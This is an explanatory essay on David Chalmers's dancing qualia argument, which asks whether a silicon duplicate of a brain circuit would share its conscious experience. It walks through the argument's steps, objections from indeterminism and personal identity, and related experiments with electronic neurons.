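# The dancing qualia argument: switching between a neural circuit and its silicon duplicate

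## The claim that the same organization gives the same experience

The dancing qualia argument is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind about whether conscious experience depends on the material of a brain or only on the way the brain's parts work together. David Chalmers first published it in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) and gave a fuller version in his book *The Conscious Mind* (1996). Experience here means what it is like for a subject to be in some state, and qualia (singular quale) are the qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache hurts. Chalmers concludes that a silicon copy of a person's brain would have the same experiences as the person if it reproduced the brain's organization closely enough.

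Most participants in the debate grant that experience depends on the physical world in some regular way. Chalmers separates two questions about this dependence. The first, which divides physicalists and dualists, is whether the physical facts guarantee experience absolutely, or only because a further law of nature happens to hold, as the law of gravity does. The second is which physical properties experience depends on. Candidates include the biochemistry of neurons, some quantum feature of the brain, and the pattern of causes and effects among the brain's parts, whatever those parts are. Chalmers's argument is meant to support the third candidate, and following it doesn't require settling the dispute over physicalism.

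### Functional organization

The pattern of causes and effects is called functional organization. Chalmers defines a functional organization by specifying a number of components, a number of possible states for each component, and the dependencies among them. The dependencies determine how each component's state follows from the inputs and the previous states of all the components, and how the outputs follow from the components' previous states. The definition leaves open what the components are and what their states consist in.

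A device with one button, one lamp and two components, A and B, can illustrate this. Each component is either on or off, and time runs in ticks. A is on if someone pressed the button at the previous tick, and off otherwise. B is on if A and B differed at the previous tick, and off if they matched. The lamp is lit if B was on at the previous tick, and off otherwise. A press lasting one tick therefore reverses the lamp three ticks later, and the lamp stays that way until another press reverses it.

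An engineer could build the device from two small electronic circuits, counting a high voltage as "on". Two people could also implement it with cards. Each would hold a card with a black side and a white side, watch the button and the other person's card, and turn their own card according to a rule. One of them would also work the lamp. The two versions share no material, but they have the same functional organization because they have the same number of components, the same number of states for each component and the same dependencies.

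The dependencies must hold for every case, including cases that never come up. A and B have four joint states, and the button is either pressed or not, so the device has to satisfy eight conditionals of the form "if this, then that next". Two people who happened to turn their cards over in the right sequence would not realize the organization. Chalmers uses this point against the objection that a pail of water or the economy of Bolivia might have the organization of a brain by accident. For a system of a billion parts with ten states each, he puts the number of conditionals at a 1 followed by a billion zeros, and each has to hold reliably, so nothing satisfies them all by luck.

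Any physical system has many functional organizations, because one can divide it into parts and states more or less finely. This fineness is called grain. A description of the lamp device as a single component with two states, lit and dark, doesn't determine what the lamp will do next, because it leaves out whether a press is still on its way through A. Similarly, one could treat a brain's two hemispheres as a system of two components, but a very simple machine could share that organization and behave nothing like a person. Chalmers therefore requires a grain fine enough to fix a system's behavioural dispositions, meaning what it would do or say in any circumstances. He usually works at the level of individual neurons, though in the book he allows that a coarser level might be enough and that a finer one might be necessary.

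On this definition, two systems can behave identically without having the same organization. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a look-up table that stores a response to every possible pattern of inputs. Such a table could match a person's behaviour perfectly, but its parts do not depend on one another in the way the person's neurons do, so Chalmers's argument does not commit him to saying that it has experiences.

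Chalmers also requires that the two systems be in corresponding states at the time in question. Two copies of the lamp device, one with B on and the other with B off, have the same possible states and the same dependencies, but the same press turns one lamp off and the other on. Chalmers's own example is a sleeping twin, who might count as sharing his organization but certainly does not share his experiences. Systems that share their organization at a fine enough grain and are in corresponding states are functional isomorphs of each other.

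### The principle, and two ways to deny it

According to the principle of organizational invariance, if a system has conscious experiences, then every functional isomorph of that system has experiences of exactly the same quality. The parts can be neurons, silicon chips or, in Chalmers's example, beer cans and ping-pong balls, as long as the organization is the same.

The principle is a conditional, so, as Mogensen (2025) points out in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, it is consistent with every possible isomorph of a human brain being built of neurons and other brain cells. Chalmers accepts this. If silicon could not do what a neuron does (because, say, no computation can reproduce a neuron's function), silicon systems would not be counterexamples to the principle, but it would also have no implications for them.

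Similarly, describing the organization at a finer grain makes the principle safer but means it rules out less. At the finest grain, only a physical replica of a person would count as an isomorph. Chalmers observes that many philosophers who think a replica without consciousness is logically possible would not deny that any actual replica would be conscious. His principle is controversial because he uses a much coarser grain, at which a chip could in principle replace a cell.

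There are two ways to reject the principle. The first is the hypothesis of absent qualia, which holds that an isomorph of a conscious being might have no experience at all. Block (1978) gave this hypothesis its best-known form. He imagined a body like a human one with a crowd of little men in its head. Each man has one trivial task, such as pressing a certain button when a certain light goes on and a certain card is on the wall, and together they carry out the whole table of states and transitions that describes you. In a second version, the billion citizens of China replace the little men, communicating by two-way radio and running the body for an hour. Block thought there was at least a prima facie doubt that such a system feels anything. John Searle similarly argued in 1980 that water pipes or wind machines could be given the right organization and still not be conscious.

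The second way to deny the claim is to grant that the isomorph has experiences but say they are of a different kind. According to the hypothesis of inverted qualia, when someone sees red, their isomorph might have a blue experience. ("Blue experience" here means the kind of experience the speaker usually has on looking at blue things, whatever word the isomorph uses for its own.) The idea goes back at least to John Locke, who in the seventeenth century wondered whether a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, Block and Jerry Fodor were the first to use inversion against functionalism, in 1972. Chalmers names Sydney Shoemaker and Terence Horgan, writing in the 1980s, as philosophers who took this position. If they are right, organization may guarantee that a system has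 experiences without determining which ones, and that would depend on something else, perhaps neurophysiology.

One can accept the possibility of absent qualia or of inverted qualia without accepting the other. Shoemaker thought inversion coherent but argued against absent qualia in *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*, a reply to Block. Chalmers has to exclude both to show that the same organization gives the same experience.

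Blindsight and crossed wiring in the visual system are not counterexamples to this claim, because neither involves two systems with the same fine-grained organization and different experiences. Patients with blindsight can discriminate objects in a region where they report seeing nothing, which might suggest visual processing without visual experience. Chalmers answers that their organization differs from a sighted person's, because they lack the usual direct access to the visual information and it does not guide their behaviour in the usual way. Someone whose wiring between the retina and the central areas of the brain has been crossed since birth would learn to call the sky blue like everyone else, and might still have inverted colour experiences. But the crossed wiring is itself a difference in fine-grained organization.

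It also might not be possible to invert human colour experience without anyone finding out, because people can distinguish more steps of hue between red and blue than between yellow and green. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, simply exchanging opposite hues would leave the inverted person unable to tell apart some shades that others can. Chalmers grants his opponents a symmetrical colour space and still argues that inversion between isomorphs is impossible.

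### Why the dispute had stalled

So far, the case against the principle rests mostly on what seems odd. A nation with radios does not seem like the sort of thing that could have a headache. Block acknowledged that a lump of grey matter does not seem like that sort of thing either. He answered that we know from our own case that brains have qualia, so we have reason to ignore the oddness there, but we have no such knowledge about systems made of little men. He added that these systems are designed to mimic us, and that this design, rather than pain, best explains why they wince. He concluded that the burden of proof lies with the functionalist.

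Chalmers responds to Block's example, in which the population of China is organized to work like a brain. He suggests imagining the population sped up about a million times and shrunk to the size of a head. The result would look much like a brain with tiny people in place of neurons, and it is hard to see why neurons should be better than tiny people at supporting experience. I think Block's asymmetry remains, but it is an asymmetry in what we know. We know first-hand that brains support experience, but this is no evidence that other systems lack it.

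Experiments conducted from outside could not show whether the silicon system has the same experience as the original. The two are functional isomorphs and share all their behavioural dispositions, so the silicon system would answer any question as the original would.

Chalmers tries to resolve the stand-off with a reductio ad absurdum: he assumes the opposite of his conclusion and argues that this leads to an unacceptable result. A mathematical reductio proves its conclusion because the result is a contradiction. His ends in a situation that can be described without contradiction but that he finds extremely implausible, so the argument is only as strong as that implausibility.

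Chalmers also limits his claim to natural, or empirical, possibility, meaning what the laws of nature allow. A plate that flies upward when someone lets go of it above a planet's surface is logically possible, since the description contains no contradiction, but it is naturally impossible. He argues that absent and inverted qualia are impossible in this second sense. He grants that both are intelligible, and in the same book he uses their logical possibility against reductive functionalism, the view that being conscious just is being in a certain functional state. This is consistent with his argument, which concerns a law connecting organization and experience in the actual world. He remarks in the paper that one can imagine a world without relativity, and that this doesn't count against Einstein's theory. Likewise, being able to imagine a silicon duplicate without experience is not by itself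 an objection to his claim.

Chalmers supposes that inverted qualia are empirically possible, and that a person is having a red experience while their silicon isomorph is having a blue one. A series of part-neural, part-silicon brains connects the two, and somewhere in that series two brains differ in no more than a tenth of their makeup yet have noticeably different experiences. Chalmers then adds to the first of these two brains a silicon duplicate of the circuit in which they differ, with a switch that determines which circuit drives the rest of the brain. Throwing the switch should change the person's experience, say from red to blue, and throwing it repeatedly should make the two colours "dance". But the two circuits do the same job, so the person's functional organization stays as it would have been without the switch. The person says nothing unusual and, Chalmers argues, forms no judgement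 that anything has changed. He finds it far more plausible that a rational person who is paying attention would notice such a change, so he rejects the supposition that inverted qualia are possible. The same reasoning works against absent qualia, with experience that alternates between vivid and faint.

Chalmers describes this argument and its companion, in which experience fades as chips replace neurons one by one, as "only plausibility arguments". He says proof is generally out of reach on the subject of consciousness, since we cannot even disprove the hypothesis that there is just one conscious being. He compares the two thought experiments to Schrödinger's cat, which quantum mechanics seems to describe as both alive and dead. Every interpretation of quantum mechanics has to give some account of the cat, and some accounts are easier to believe than others, though the thought experiment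 doesn't settle which interpretation is right. Similarly, an opponent can still believe that absent or inverted qualia are possible, but must then accept that someone could stare at an apple while their experience of it changed from red to blue and back, and never notice.

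## Building the two brains and the switch between them

An opponent of the principle has to accept that an apple could change from red to blue in someone's experience without their noticing only if every step leading to that conclusion holds. The first step is to suppose that a person's silicon isomorph has a blue experience where the person has a red one. This pair alone is no problem for the opponent. Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) point out in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument* that two different experiences can fit the same set of judgements equally well. It would be much stranger for one subject to go from the red experience to the blue one and miss the change.

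Chalmers therefore needs the same person to have the two experiences one after the other. Replacing the whole brain with the silicon one might produce a different person, so he needs a part of the brain that is small enough for the person to survive its replacement, but large enough that replacing it changes how the apple looks.

### From neurons to chips

To find this part, he imagines a series of brains running from the person to the silicon isomorph. In the first altered brain, engineers have replaced one neuron with a chip that does the same local job. Transducers convert the electrical signals and chemical ions arriving from other neurons into a digital signal, the chip computes on it, and effectors convert the result into the electrical and chemical outputs the neuron would have produced. In the next brain, chips replace two neighbouring neurons and exchange digital signals directly,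 so they need no transducers or effectors between them. As the silicon region grows, biochemistry is essential only along its border and in the remaining neurons, and in the last brain it is not essential at all. If glial cells (brain cells other than neurons) turn out to matter to the processing, the engineers replace them too.

Every brain in the series is a functional isomorph of the person's original brain, and the brains differ only in how much of their organization runs on silicon.

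One might object that nobody could carry out such a replacement, since there might not be enough room in the skull for the chips, for instance. Chalmers answers that a technical obstacle like this has no clear bearing on the principle. He argues that gradual replacement will surely be possible between some pairs of isomorphs, and that it would be arbitrary to hold that organization fixes experience for those pairs but not for pairs whose parts are awkward to fit. This seems right for a problem like lack of room, which has nothing obvious to do with experience.

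The argument relies only on the difference in experience between the brains at the two ends, so it doesn't matter what the brains in the middle experience. The colour might shift gradually through purple, change all at once, or jump about from one brain to the next. In the book, Chalmers adds that the middle brains might experience new colours, because perhaps no familiar colour would fit the way these systems sort and compare things. He finds this odd but not vastly implausible.

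### Choosing two neighbours

Chalmers considers brains in which chips have replaced 10 percent of the original, 20 percent, and so on up to 90 percent. Including the original brain and its full silicon duplicate, this makes eleven brains and ten steps between them. He claims that at least one step makes a noticeable difference to experience, because nobody could get from red to blue in ten unnoticeable steps.

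This assumes that experiences can differ without the difference being noticeable. Chalmers argues that they can, because if our experience stayed the same whenever a change in a patch of paint was too slight to notice, a thousand such changes could turn red paint blue, and red and blue paint would produce the same experience, which is ridiculous. But these unnoticeable differences are very small. Ten of them would at most take someone from one shade of red to a subtly different shade.

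Chalmers calls two experiences significantly different if the difference would be noticeable to one person who had both. But in his scenario a person has both and notices nothing, so an opponent could say that the difference isn't significant by this definition. The definition should therefore refer to ordinary comparisons, such as those an unaltered person makes between two colour samples. The opponent has no reason to deny that red and blue are far apart on that measure.

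The reasoning about the ten steps is a simple piece of arithmetic. Say that two experiences are D just-noticeable steps apart if going from one to the other takes at least D changes that are each barely large enough to notice. Let the series have n stages, and let d₁, d₂, …, dₙ be the differences in experience across the stages, measured in the same unit. However experience wanders along the way, these differences together have to cover the distance between the ends:

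d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ ≥ D

If every difference between neighbours were smaller than D/n, the sum would be smaller than D. So at least one pair of neighbours differs by D/n or more. If D/n is at least 1, that difference is noticeable.

Chalmers gives no figure for D, so the numbers here are only an illustration. If red and blue lie 30 steps apart and the series has ten stages, some pair of neighbours differs by at least 3 steps, which an ordinary person would notice easily. If the isomorph instead experiences a somewhat darker red, 9 steps away, the guaranteed difference falls to 0.9 steps. The change could spread evenly over the ten stages without a noticeable difference between any two neighbours, so the argument does not rule out a mild inversion.

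The table uses the same invented values of D to show how the guarantee depends on the size of the part the engineers replace at each stage.

| Share of the brain replaced per stage | Number of stages (n) | Guaranteed difference if D = 30 | Guaranteed difference if D = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 10 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 5 | 6 | 1.8 |
| 25% | 4 | 7.5 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 2 | 15 | 4.5 |

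If only one percent of the brain is replaced at a time, even the change from red to blue could happen without a noticeable difference at any stage. Replacing larger parts makes milder inversions noticeable, and a fifth of the brain at a time would be enough for the inversion of 9 steps. But Chalmers can't keep enlarging the part. If it were half the brain, he says, one might reasonably suggest that throwing the switch creates a new person, and it wouldn't be strange for a new person to notice no change. He thinks 20 or 25 percent might still be safe, which would leave open only inversions made up of four or five unnoticeable changes. Van Heuveln and colleagues doubt that a single subject undergoes the change even when the part is just the visual cortex.

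Chalmers's better reply to the problem of mild inversions is that experience very probably does not depend equally on all areas of the brain. If colour experience depends largely on one small area of the visual cortex, nearly all of D falls within the stage in which the engineers replace that area. An inversion of 9 steps would then produce a difference of about 9 steps in that stage, and the replaced part could be much smaller than a tenth of the brain, so the argument would work against any inversion large enough to notice.

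If a small area is responsible for colour, the scenario is also simpler because the engineers can replace that area first, and the subject can be a person with an ordinary brain. In the general case, the noticeable difference might lie between a brain that is 40 percent silicon and one that is 50 percent silicon, so the subject would already have a substantially artificial brain and perhaps an unfamiliar kind of colour experience.

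However, the reply depends on an empirical assumption. If colour experience instead depends on activity across much of the brain, the arithmetic applies again, and the argument shows at most that a person and an isomorph can't be ten or more steps apart. Chalmers says that such a small gap between organization and experience would be unthreatening. He also says it would be odd for the world to permit only small inversions, since one would expect experiences to be invertible across the board or not at all. This appeal to simplicity is reasonable, but the switch doesn't support it, since nobody expects a person to notice a change of 0.9 steps.

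### The backup circuit and its two wirings

Chalmers casts himself as one of the two neighbours and calls the other Bill. Where Chalmers has neurons in a certain region, Bill has silicon, and this is the only physical difference between them. When they look at an apple, Chalmers has a red experience and Bill, let us suppose, has a blue one. (Bill's experience may really be closer to red than that, which makes no difference as long as the gap is noticeable.)

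An engineer now installs a copy of Bill's silicon circuit in Chalmers's head as a backup, with its own transducers and effectors. The switch controls the points where the two circuits affect the rest of the brain. Flipping it pushes the neural circuit's connections out of the way and attaches the silicon circuit's effectors, and flipping it back restores the neural connections.

Chalmers allows two ways of wiring the circuits. Both could receive incoming signals all the time, so that the switch changes only which one sends signals out. Alternatively, the unused circuit could be disconnected from the brain in both directions. He says that full disconnection would change a few details but not the moral.

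The choice matters for two reasons. A backup that receives every signal does everything the neural circuit does except influence the rest of the brain, so it might already contribute something to the person's experience. A disconnected backup avoids this doubt, but it has no way of tracking what the neural circuit is doing.

The device with a button, a lamp and two components, A and B, shows why this is a problem. B reverses its state if A was on at the previous tick, and otherwise stays as it was. Suppose we add a spare B and a switch that determines whether B or the spare controls the lamp. If the spare receives A's signals and starts in the same state as B, the two will match at every later tick, and throwing the switch won't change the lamp. If the spare starts in the same state but has no connection to A, one press of the button reverses B but not the spare. Throwing the switch then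 reverses the lamp without another press. If the spare receives A's signals but starts in the opposite state to B, every press reverses both, so they stay opposite.

Functional isomorphs have to be in corresponding states, so a connected backup has to start in the right state, and someone has to copy the neural circuit's current state into a disconnected one just before throwing the switch. Van Heuveln and colleagues include this requirement explicitly in their version, in which the switch exchanges a man's whole visual cortex for a silicon duplicate. In their version, the two cortices have to match in organization at the moment of the exchange.

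### Throwing the switch

Before the engineer installs the backup circuit, Chalmers is having a red experience of the apple on his desk. He presumably still has it after the installation, because the backup plays no part in his processing. Then someone throws the switch, and the silicon circuit takes over. Chalmers is now the same as Bill, apart from an idle neural circuit, which the engineer could destroy. Bill was having a blue experience, so Chalmers should now be having one too. This change from red to blue is the flip. If the engineer keeps the neural circuit and someone throws the switch back, the red experience returns.

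Inferring that a system has Bill's experience because it is the same as Bill assumes that experience depends on what the system is like now, not on its past. The switch can give Chalmers a circuit like Bill's but not Bill's history. He acknowledges this gap with the example that a person born in the Southern Hemisphere might have a green experience where a physical twin born in the North has a red one. The switch couldn't test this, because it doesn't change where anyone was born.

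Chalmers thinks this possibility was never very plausible. The past can affect our experience by changing the physical structure of our brains, but here it would have to make a difference without leaving any trace in the present. In a note in the book, he mentions a related suggestion by William Lycan and James Bogen that a system which acquired its organization by accident would lack qualia, because qualia require teleology (roughly, parts that have a purpose). He objects that whether a system has experience would then depend on its history. The dancing qualia argument gives people who accept that consequence no reason to reject it.

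The argument has a similar gap concerning speed. The backup circuit has to run at the speed of the neurons it replaces, or its signals will arrive at the wrong time, so the argument can't apply directly to an isomorph that is much faster or slower than a brain. A circuit made of beer cans, for example, would presumably be far too slow. Chalmers suggests performing the experiment on a speeded-up or slowed-down version of the system instead. This would show that beer cans running at the speed of neurons have the same experiences as a brain, but not whether those experiences change when the beer cans slow down. He thinks it would be quite arbitrary if a change of speed could invert qualia when nothing else could. That seems fair, but the isomorphs that people find hardest to accept as conscious, such as a nation of people communicating by radio, are also likely to be slow, so the conclusion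 about them depends on this extra judgement.

Terence Horgan suggested another problem to Chalmers in conversation. In his example, the brain's inputs are rewired so that blue things put the central areas into the state that red things used to cause. The connections leading out of the central areas are also rewired, so that the rest of the brain behaves as before. The person's experience of blue things would almost certainly change from blue to red, while their behaviour stayed the same. If someone could switch this rewiring on and off, the experience would switch back and forth, so perhaps dancing qualia aren't absurd.

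Chalmers makes two replies. First, rewiring the outputs would be an enormous task, because the central areas send out memories, motor instructions and much else, and no simple rule turns a "blue" output into the corresponding "red" one. Finding the right output would probably require simulating the entire central area, and the simulation would then be determining the outputs. Second, this rewiring preserves only the person's behavioural dispositions and changes the functional organization. The central areas are in a different state, so the person could form new beliefs. Chalmers imagines that the person would notice the colours changing and try to react, but would feel as if a puppeteer were interfering with their actions. His own scenario does not allow for such new beliefs, because the two circuits are isomorphic at a fine grain. The example shows that constant behaviour alone would not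 be enough for the argument.

### Brains in which chance plays a part

Chalmers says that after someone throws the switch, his functional organization develops just as it would have otherwise. This seems to require a fact about how it would have developed. In *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, Aides supposes that the brain is indeterministic, so that the same state and inputs can have different outcomes. He treats whether the brain is indeterministic as an open question, and cites a report that neural noise affects the timing of binocular rivalry (when the two eyes receive different images and perception alternates between them).

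In an indeterministic brain, the neural circuit and its silicon duplicate could quickly end up in different states and send out different signals, even though they have the same organization. Aides labels them A and B. When someone flips the switch repeatedly, the rest of the brain receives a mixture of signals, ABAB, which may produce outputs that A alone could not. He compares this to a video-generating program that involves chance. Two runs from the same starting point produce slightly different videos, which a viewer might be unable to tell apart. But if someone makes a third video by alternating frames from the first two, the viewer may easily notice that something is wrong. In the same way, the person might notice the switching, and Chalmers would have no grounds for ruling this out.

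A toy example suggests that Aides is right about the mixture. Suppose a circuit is always in state 0 or 1, sends out its current state, and has a 1 percent chance of changing at each tick. Its duplicate has exactly the same probabilities, and both start at 0 and run independently. After 50 ticks, there is a 43 percent chance that they are in different states. If they are, and someone throws the switch at every tick, the rest of the brain will probably receive 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The chance of ten changes in a row is about 82 percent for the mixture, but only 1 in 10²⁰ for a single circuit. Anything in the brain that is sensitive to rapid alternation would react to the switching, even though the two circuits have the same probabilities.

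But if each throw of the switch also passes the current state to the circuit taking over, the difference disappears. At every tick there is one current state and a 1 percent chance of leaving it, whichever circuit is in control. The probability of any sequence of outputs is the product of the probabilities of its steps. These are the same for neurons and silicon, so every sequence is exactly as likely with the switching as without it.

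If the brain is indeterministic, the definition of a functional isomorph must therefore require the same probability for every transition as well as corresponding states. The probabilities must also match given the state of the rest of the brain, since noise in one circuit may be correlated with noise in its surroundings. Chalmers comes close to saying this elsewhere in the book, in a note on whether a computer could simulate a noisy brain. He suggests that, to be safe, the simulation should also approximate the distribution of the noise.

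With these requirements in place, Chalmers can say only that throwing the switch doesn't change the probability of any judgement, not that the person makes the same judgements they would have made otherwise. Right after the switch is thrown, the person might think "my colours just changed", but they would have been exactly as likely to think so if it hadn't been. If a judgement is no more likely when experience changes than when it stays the same, it doesn't seem to count as noticing the change. So equal probabilities are enough for the argument, provided that the circuits are in corresponding states when the switch is thrown.

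There is also a reply if the circuits do drift apart. Suppose the backup circuit were made of living neurons instead of silicon. The opponent would then have no reason to expect a change of colour, since the material is the same. But two living circuits with independent noise would drift apart just as a living one and a silicon one do, and switching between them would produce the same kind of mixture. If the person noticed something wrong, they would notice it with either backup, so it could not be the change from red to blue. Aides also concedes that such a mixture might not seem wrong to the person, because the visual noise we have with closed eyes and the sounds of tinnitus seem rather like it already.

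### Electronic neurons in living circuits

Laboratory work has produced something loosely similar to the backup circuit. *Electronic neuron within a ganglion of a leech (Hirudo medicinalis)* (Aliaga, Busca and colleagues, 2003) describes an electronic device that imitates a neuron and the synapse through which it acts on another cell. The researchers worked with a ganglion, a cluster of roughly 200 pairs of neurons, in a dish of saline solution. In ten experiments, they recorded how a second cell responded when they stimulated a living pressure-sensitive neuron, and then when they stimulated the device instead. Once they had adjusted the strength of the artificial synapse and the rate at which its simulated transmitter disappears, the second cell fired the same number of spikes at the same times whether they stimulated the neuron or the device. This is very far from Chalmers's scenario. The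 living neuron stayed in place, and the device imitated only its effect on one other cell. The responses matched in the number and timing of spikes under one kind of stimulation, whereas an isomorph has to match in every possible case. The scale is also much smaller, since a tenth of a human brain would be ten billion cells on Chalmers's figure of 10¹¹ neurons.

Researchers have also worked with the small circuit that controls the rhythm of a lobster's stomach. In an American Physical Society account, the physicists involved say that in 1999 they put an electronic neuron in the place of one they had deliberately damaged, which is closer to a real replacement. The University of California, San Diego reported that the device had joined a group of 14 living neurons and adopted their rhythm. *Automatic calibration for hybrid circuits of living and artificial neurons* (Reyes-Sánchez, Elices and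 colleagues, 2017) reports that the signals passing between living and model neurons usually need rescaling, and that doing this by hand is often slow and difficult. *Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons*, an earlier paper by Renaud-LeMasson, LeMasson and colleagues, describes the effect of an imperfect match. The researchers connected a computer model of one neuron to the lobster circuit and tuned it until it fired at the same point in the cycle as its living counterpart. When they then increased a single conductance in the model, it fired more spikes in each burst, and the living neuron connected to it started its next burst later.

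None of these preparations could report a change in colour. Chalmers says that someone could in principle perform the switching experiment on him, but that this would be pointless because we already know he would report a constant shade of red.

### The argument in numbered steps

Chalmers says that Daniel Dennett's story "Where Am I?" (1978) distantly inspired his argument, and that Sydney Shoemaker (1982) and William Seager (1991) had discussed related situations. As the book was going to press, he came across an article by Arnold Zuboff (1994) that makes essentially the same argument. Zuboff holds that dancing qualia are impossible a priori and uses this to support reductive functionalism, which Chalmers rejects.

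Van Heuveln and colleagues treat the argument as a deduction that experience would change without the subject noticing, followed by an inductive step that rejects such a change as implausible. They accept the inductive step but think the deduction fails at the sixth step below.

1. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the laws of nature allow a person and a functional isomorph of that person to have very different experiences, such as red and blue, or a vivid experience and none.
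2. A series of functional isomorphs connects the two, and each differs from the next in at most a tenth of its makeup.
3. Ten unnoticeable differences can't add up to the difference between the two ends, so somewhere in the series there are two neighbours whose experiences differ noticeably.
4. An engineer can install in one of these neighbours a duplicate of the circuit in which the other differs, with a switch that puts either circuit in charge and leaves the functional organization as it was.
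5. Experience doesn't depend on idle circuits or on the past, so when someone throws the switch, the resulting system has the other neighbour's experience.
6. The same subject is there before and after, so that subject's experience changes noticeably.
7. The functional organization is as it would have been without the switch, so the subject forms no new judgement that anything has changed.
8. Therefore, the laws of nature allow a rational subject who is paying full attention to undergo a large change in experience without noticing it.
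9. It is extremely implausible that the laws of nature allow this.
10. Therefore, the supposition in step 1 is very probably false.

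## Checking that one person undergoes the change

Step 6 assumes that the person who has a red experience before the switch is thrown is the same person who has a blue experience afterwards. Without that assumption nothing strange happens, because we don't expect one person to notice that another person's experience is different. Van Heuveln and colleagues argue that Chalmers never justifies this assumption. They grant his others, including that laws of nature connect experiences with physical states and that people's judgements normally fit their experiences. They take no position on whether a silicon brain would have the same experiences as the original. They argue that Chalmers's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises, and that nobody can repair the gap.

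### A change of experience and an experience of change

Suppose two people take turns looking at Mars through a telescope, and one has inverted colour experience. Whenever they swap places, the colour experienced at the eyepiece changes between red and blue. But neither person sees Mars change colour, so it isn't surprising that neither reports a change.

Van Heuveln and colleagues think that Chalmers's switch may work like the telescope. In their version, the switch connects either Bob's original visual cortex or its silicon duplicate to the rest of his brain. CarboBob is the system made up of Bob's body, his original visual cortex and the rest of his brain. SiliBob is the same except that the silicon cortex replaces the original. When Bob says something about the apple, the report comes from whichever system has its cortex connected at the time. If CarboBob has a red experience and SiliBob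 a blue one, throwing the switch brings about a change of experience, because the system reporting afterward has a different experience from the one reporting before. It doesn't follow that either system experiences a change.

"Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument" asks whether the newly connected system experiences any change when someone throws the switch, which it calls the Crucial Question. According to the paper, Chalmers has to answer yes, but he gives no reason and simply treats a change of experience as if it were an experience of change. This is the equivocation the title refers to.

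They suspect that Chalmers's wording hides the gap. He describes the scenario with a single "I" or "you", which implies one person. In one article he writes that with the switch in one position "you use the natural visual cortex", and elsewhere that red and blue dance before the system's "inner eye". These phrases suggest that the part of the brain that the switch doesn't change contains a viewer, to whom one cortex shows red and the other blue. Van Heuveln and colleagues call this a homunculus fallacy, after the imaginary little man in the head who watches what the senses send in. Bob's brain without a visual cortex doesn't have Bob's visual capacities, so it can't be what sees first red and then blue.

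This criticism of the phrases is fair, but Chalmers doesn't need them. He can say that the whole person, visual cortex included, is the one who sees, and that a person can survive one part taking over from another. A car is still the same car after a mechanic changes its engine, and we don't need to find an inner part that had both engines. What matters is whether Bob is more like the car or the telescope.

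Van Heuveln and colleagues advise against counting individuals to settle whether one person undergoes the change, because there is no agreement on what makes an individual the same one. CarboBob and SiliBob are two individuals if physical realization is the standard, and one if functional organization is. Both standards seem reasonable to them, so they think any argument that relies on either will beg the question. They also describe a view on which the switch alternates between the reports of two individuals, each with a separate world of experience, but only to show that Chalmers's view isn't the only one available.

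However, a physical standard has to allow some replacement of parts. Chalmers observes that the molecular properties of our brains constantly change while the functional properties stay much the same. If any change of material made a new individual, nobody would remain the same person for long. Since Bob keeps his whole body and most of his brain, a physical standard could easily count CarboBob and SiliBob as one individual with a new part. Someone could still insist that only neurons may replace neurons, but they would have to explain why a different material in one circuit should produce a new person when everything around it stays the same.

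The Crucial Question isn't quite neutral either, because it refers to "the newly connected system" when only the cortex is newly connected. The rest of SiliBob's brain and body was working the whole time.

The question is also ambiguous in a way that matters a good deal for the objection. To "experience a change" could mean having first one experience and then a different one, or registering that this has happened. A patient whose headache stops might then take a drug that removes every trace of the last hour from the brain. The patient had a headache and then didn't have one, although nothing in the patient's present state records the difference.

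If the Crucial Question is whether SiliBob registers a change, Chalmers would answer no, because step 7 of his own argument is that SiliBob registers none. If the question is whether one subject has a red experience and then a blue one, he needs to answer yes. Whether he is entitled to that answer depends on whether CarboBob and SiliBob are the same subject, which van Heuveln and colleagues decline to decide. So far, their objection is a reasonable demand that Chalmers support step 6, but it gives no reason to think that step 6 is false.

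### Replacing the whole brain at every throw

They try to supply such a reason with a modified thought experiment. The device now replaces the whole brain instead of switching between two visual cortices. Each time someone throws the switch, it instantly copies Bob's current brain in the other material and discards the old one. There is only ever one brain, sometimes carbon and sometimes silicon. CarboBob has a red experience, someone throws the switch, and now SiliBob has a blue one.

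Van Heuveln and colleagues think it is obvious here that SiliBob doesn't experience a change. His brain is as it would have been if there had never been a carbon brain, so it makes no difference to his experience that CarboBob existed a moment ago. For unconvinced readers, they have the device replace the body as well, destroying Bob and putting a double where he was standing. The double doesn't exclaim that he has just become conscious. They say that anyone who claims he experiences a change would have to claim that he has access to CarboBob's experiences.

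They then argue that the original scenario is the same in the relevant respects. In both, only one cortex at a time affects behaviour or experience, so it doesn't matter whether the other is idle or destroyed. In both, the incoming part has to be made to match the outgoing one when the switch is thrown. Since the visual cortex is at least partly responsible for colour experience, replacing the whole brain changes Bob's colour experience if and only if replacing the visual cortex alone does.

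They also give a more exact version of the argument. Any experience of change that SiliBob has must correspond to some physical state of SiliBob. His physical state after the switch is thrown is the same as it would have been if he had been connected all along. He wouldn't experience a change if he had been connected all along, so he doesn't experience one after the switch is thrown.

This seems right if "experiencing a change" means registering it. It would then hold for a part of any size, even a single neuron, and Chalmers would accept it. They add that SiliBob would remember the apple as blue, but that is also a claim about what he could register. The argument doesn't show that no single subject had both experiences. The patient who took the drug is in the same physical state as if there had never been a headache, even though there was one and it stopped.

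The whole-brain version bears on step 6 only if it gives us reason to think that CarboBob and SiliBob are different subjects, and that the same is true when the switch replaces only a small part of the brain. Chalmers could accept the first claim, since he allows that replacing half the brain might create a new person. That is why he limits the replaced part to about a tenth, and the whole-brain version falls outside this limit. Others would say that Bob survives even the replacement of his whole brain, because his memories and character continue. If they are right, the whole-brain version is another case of one person whose experience changes from red to blue without his noticing, and it raises the same difficulty as the original.

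The second claim is doubtful. The similarities that van Heuveln and colleagues list concern the idle part and the colour of the apple, not what continues when the switch is thrown. When the device replaces the whole brain, only a pattern continues (and Bob's body, in the version that spares it). When the switch replaces a tenth of the brain, the other nine tenths keep working.

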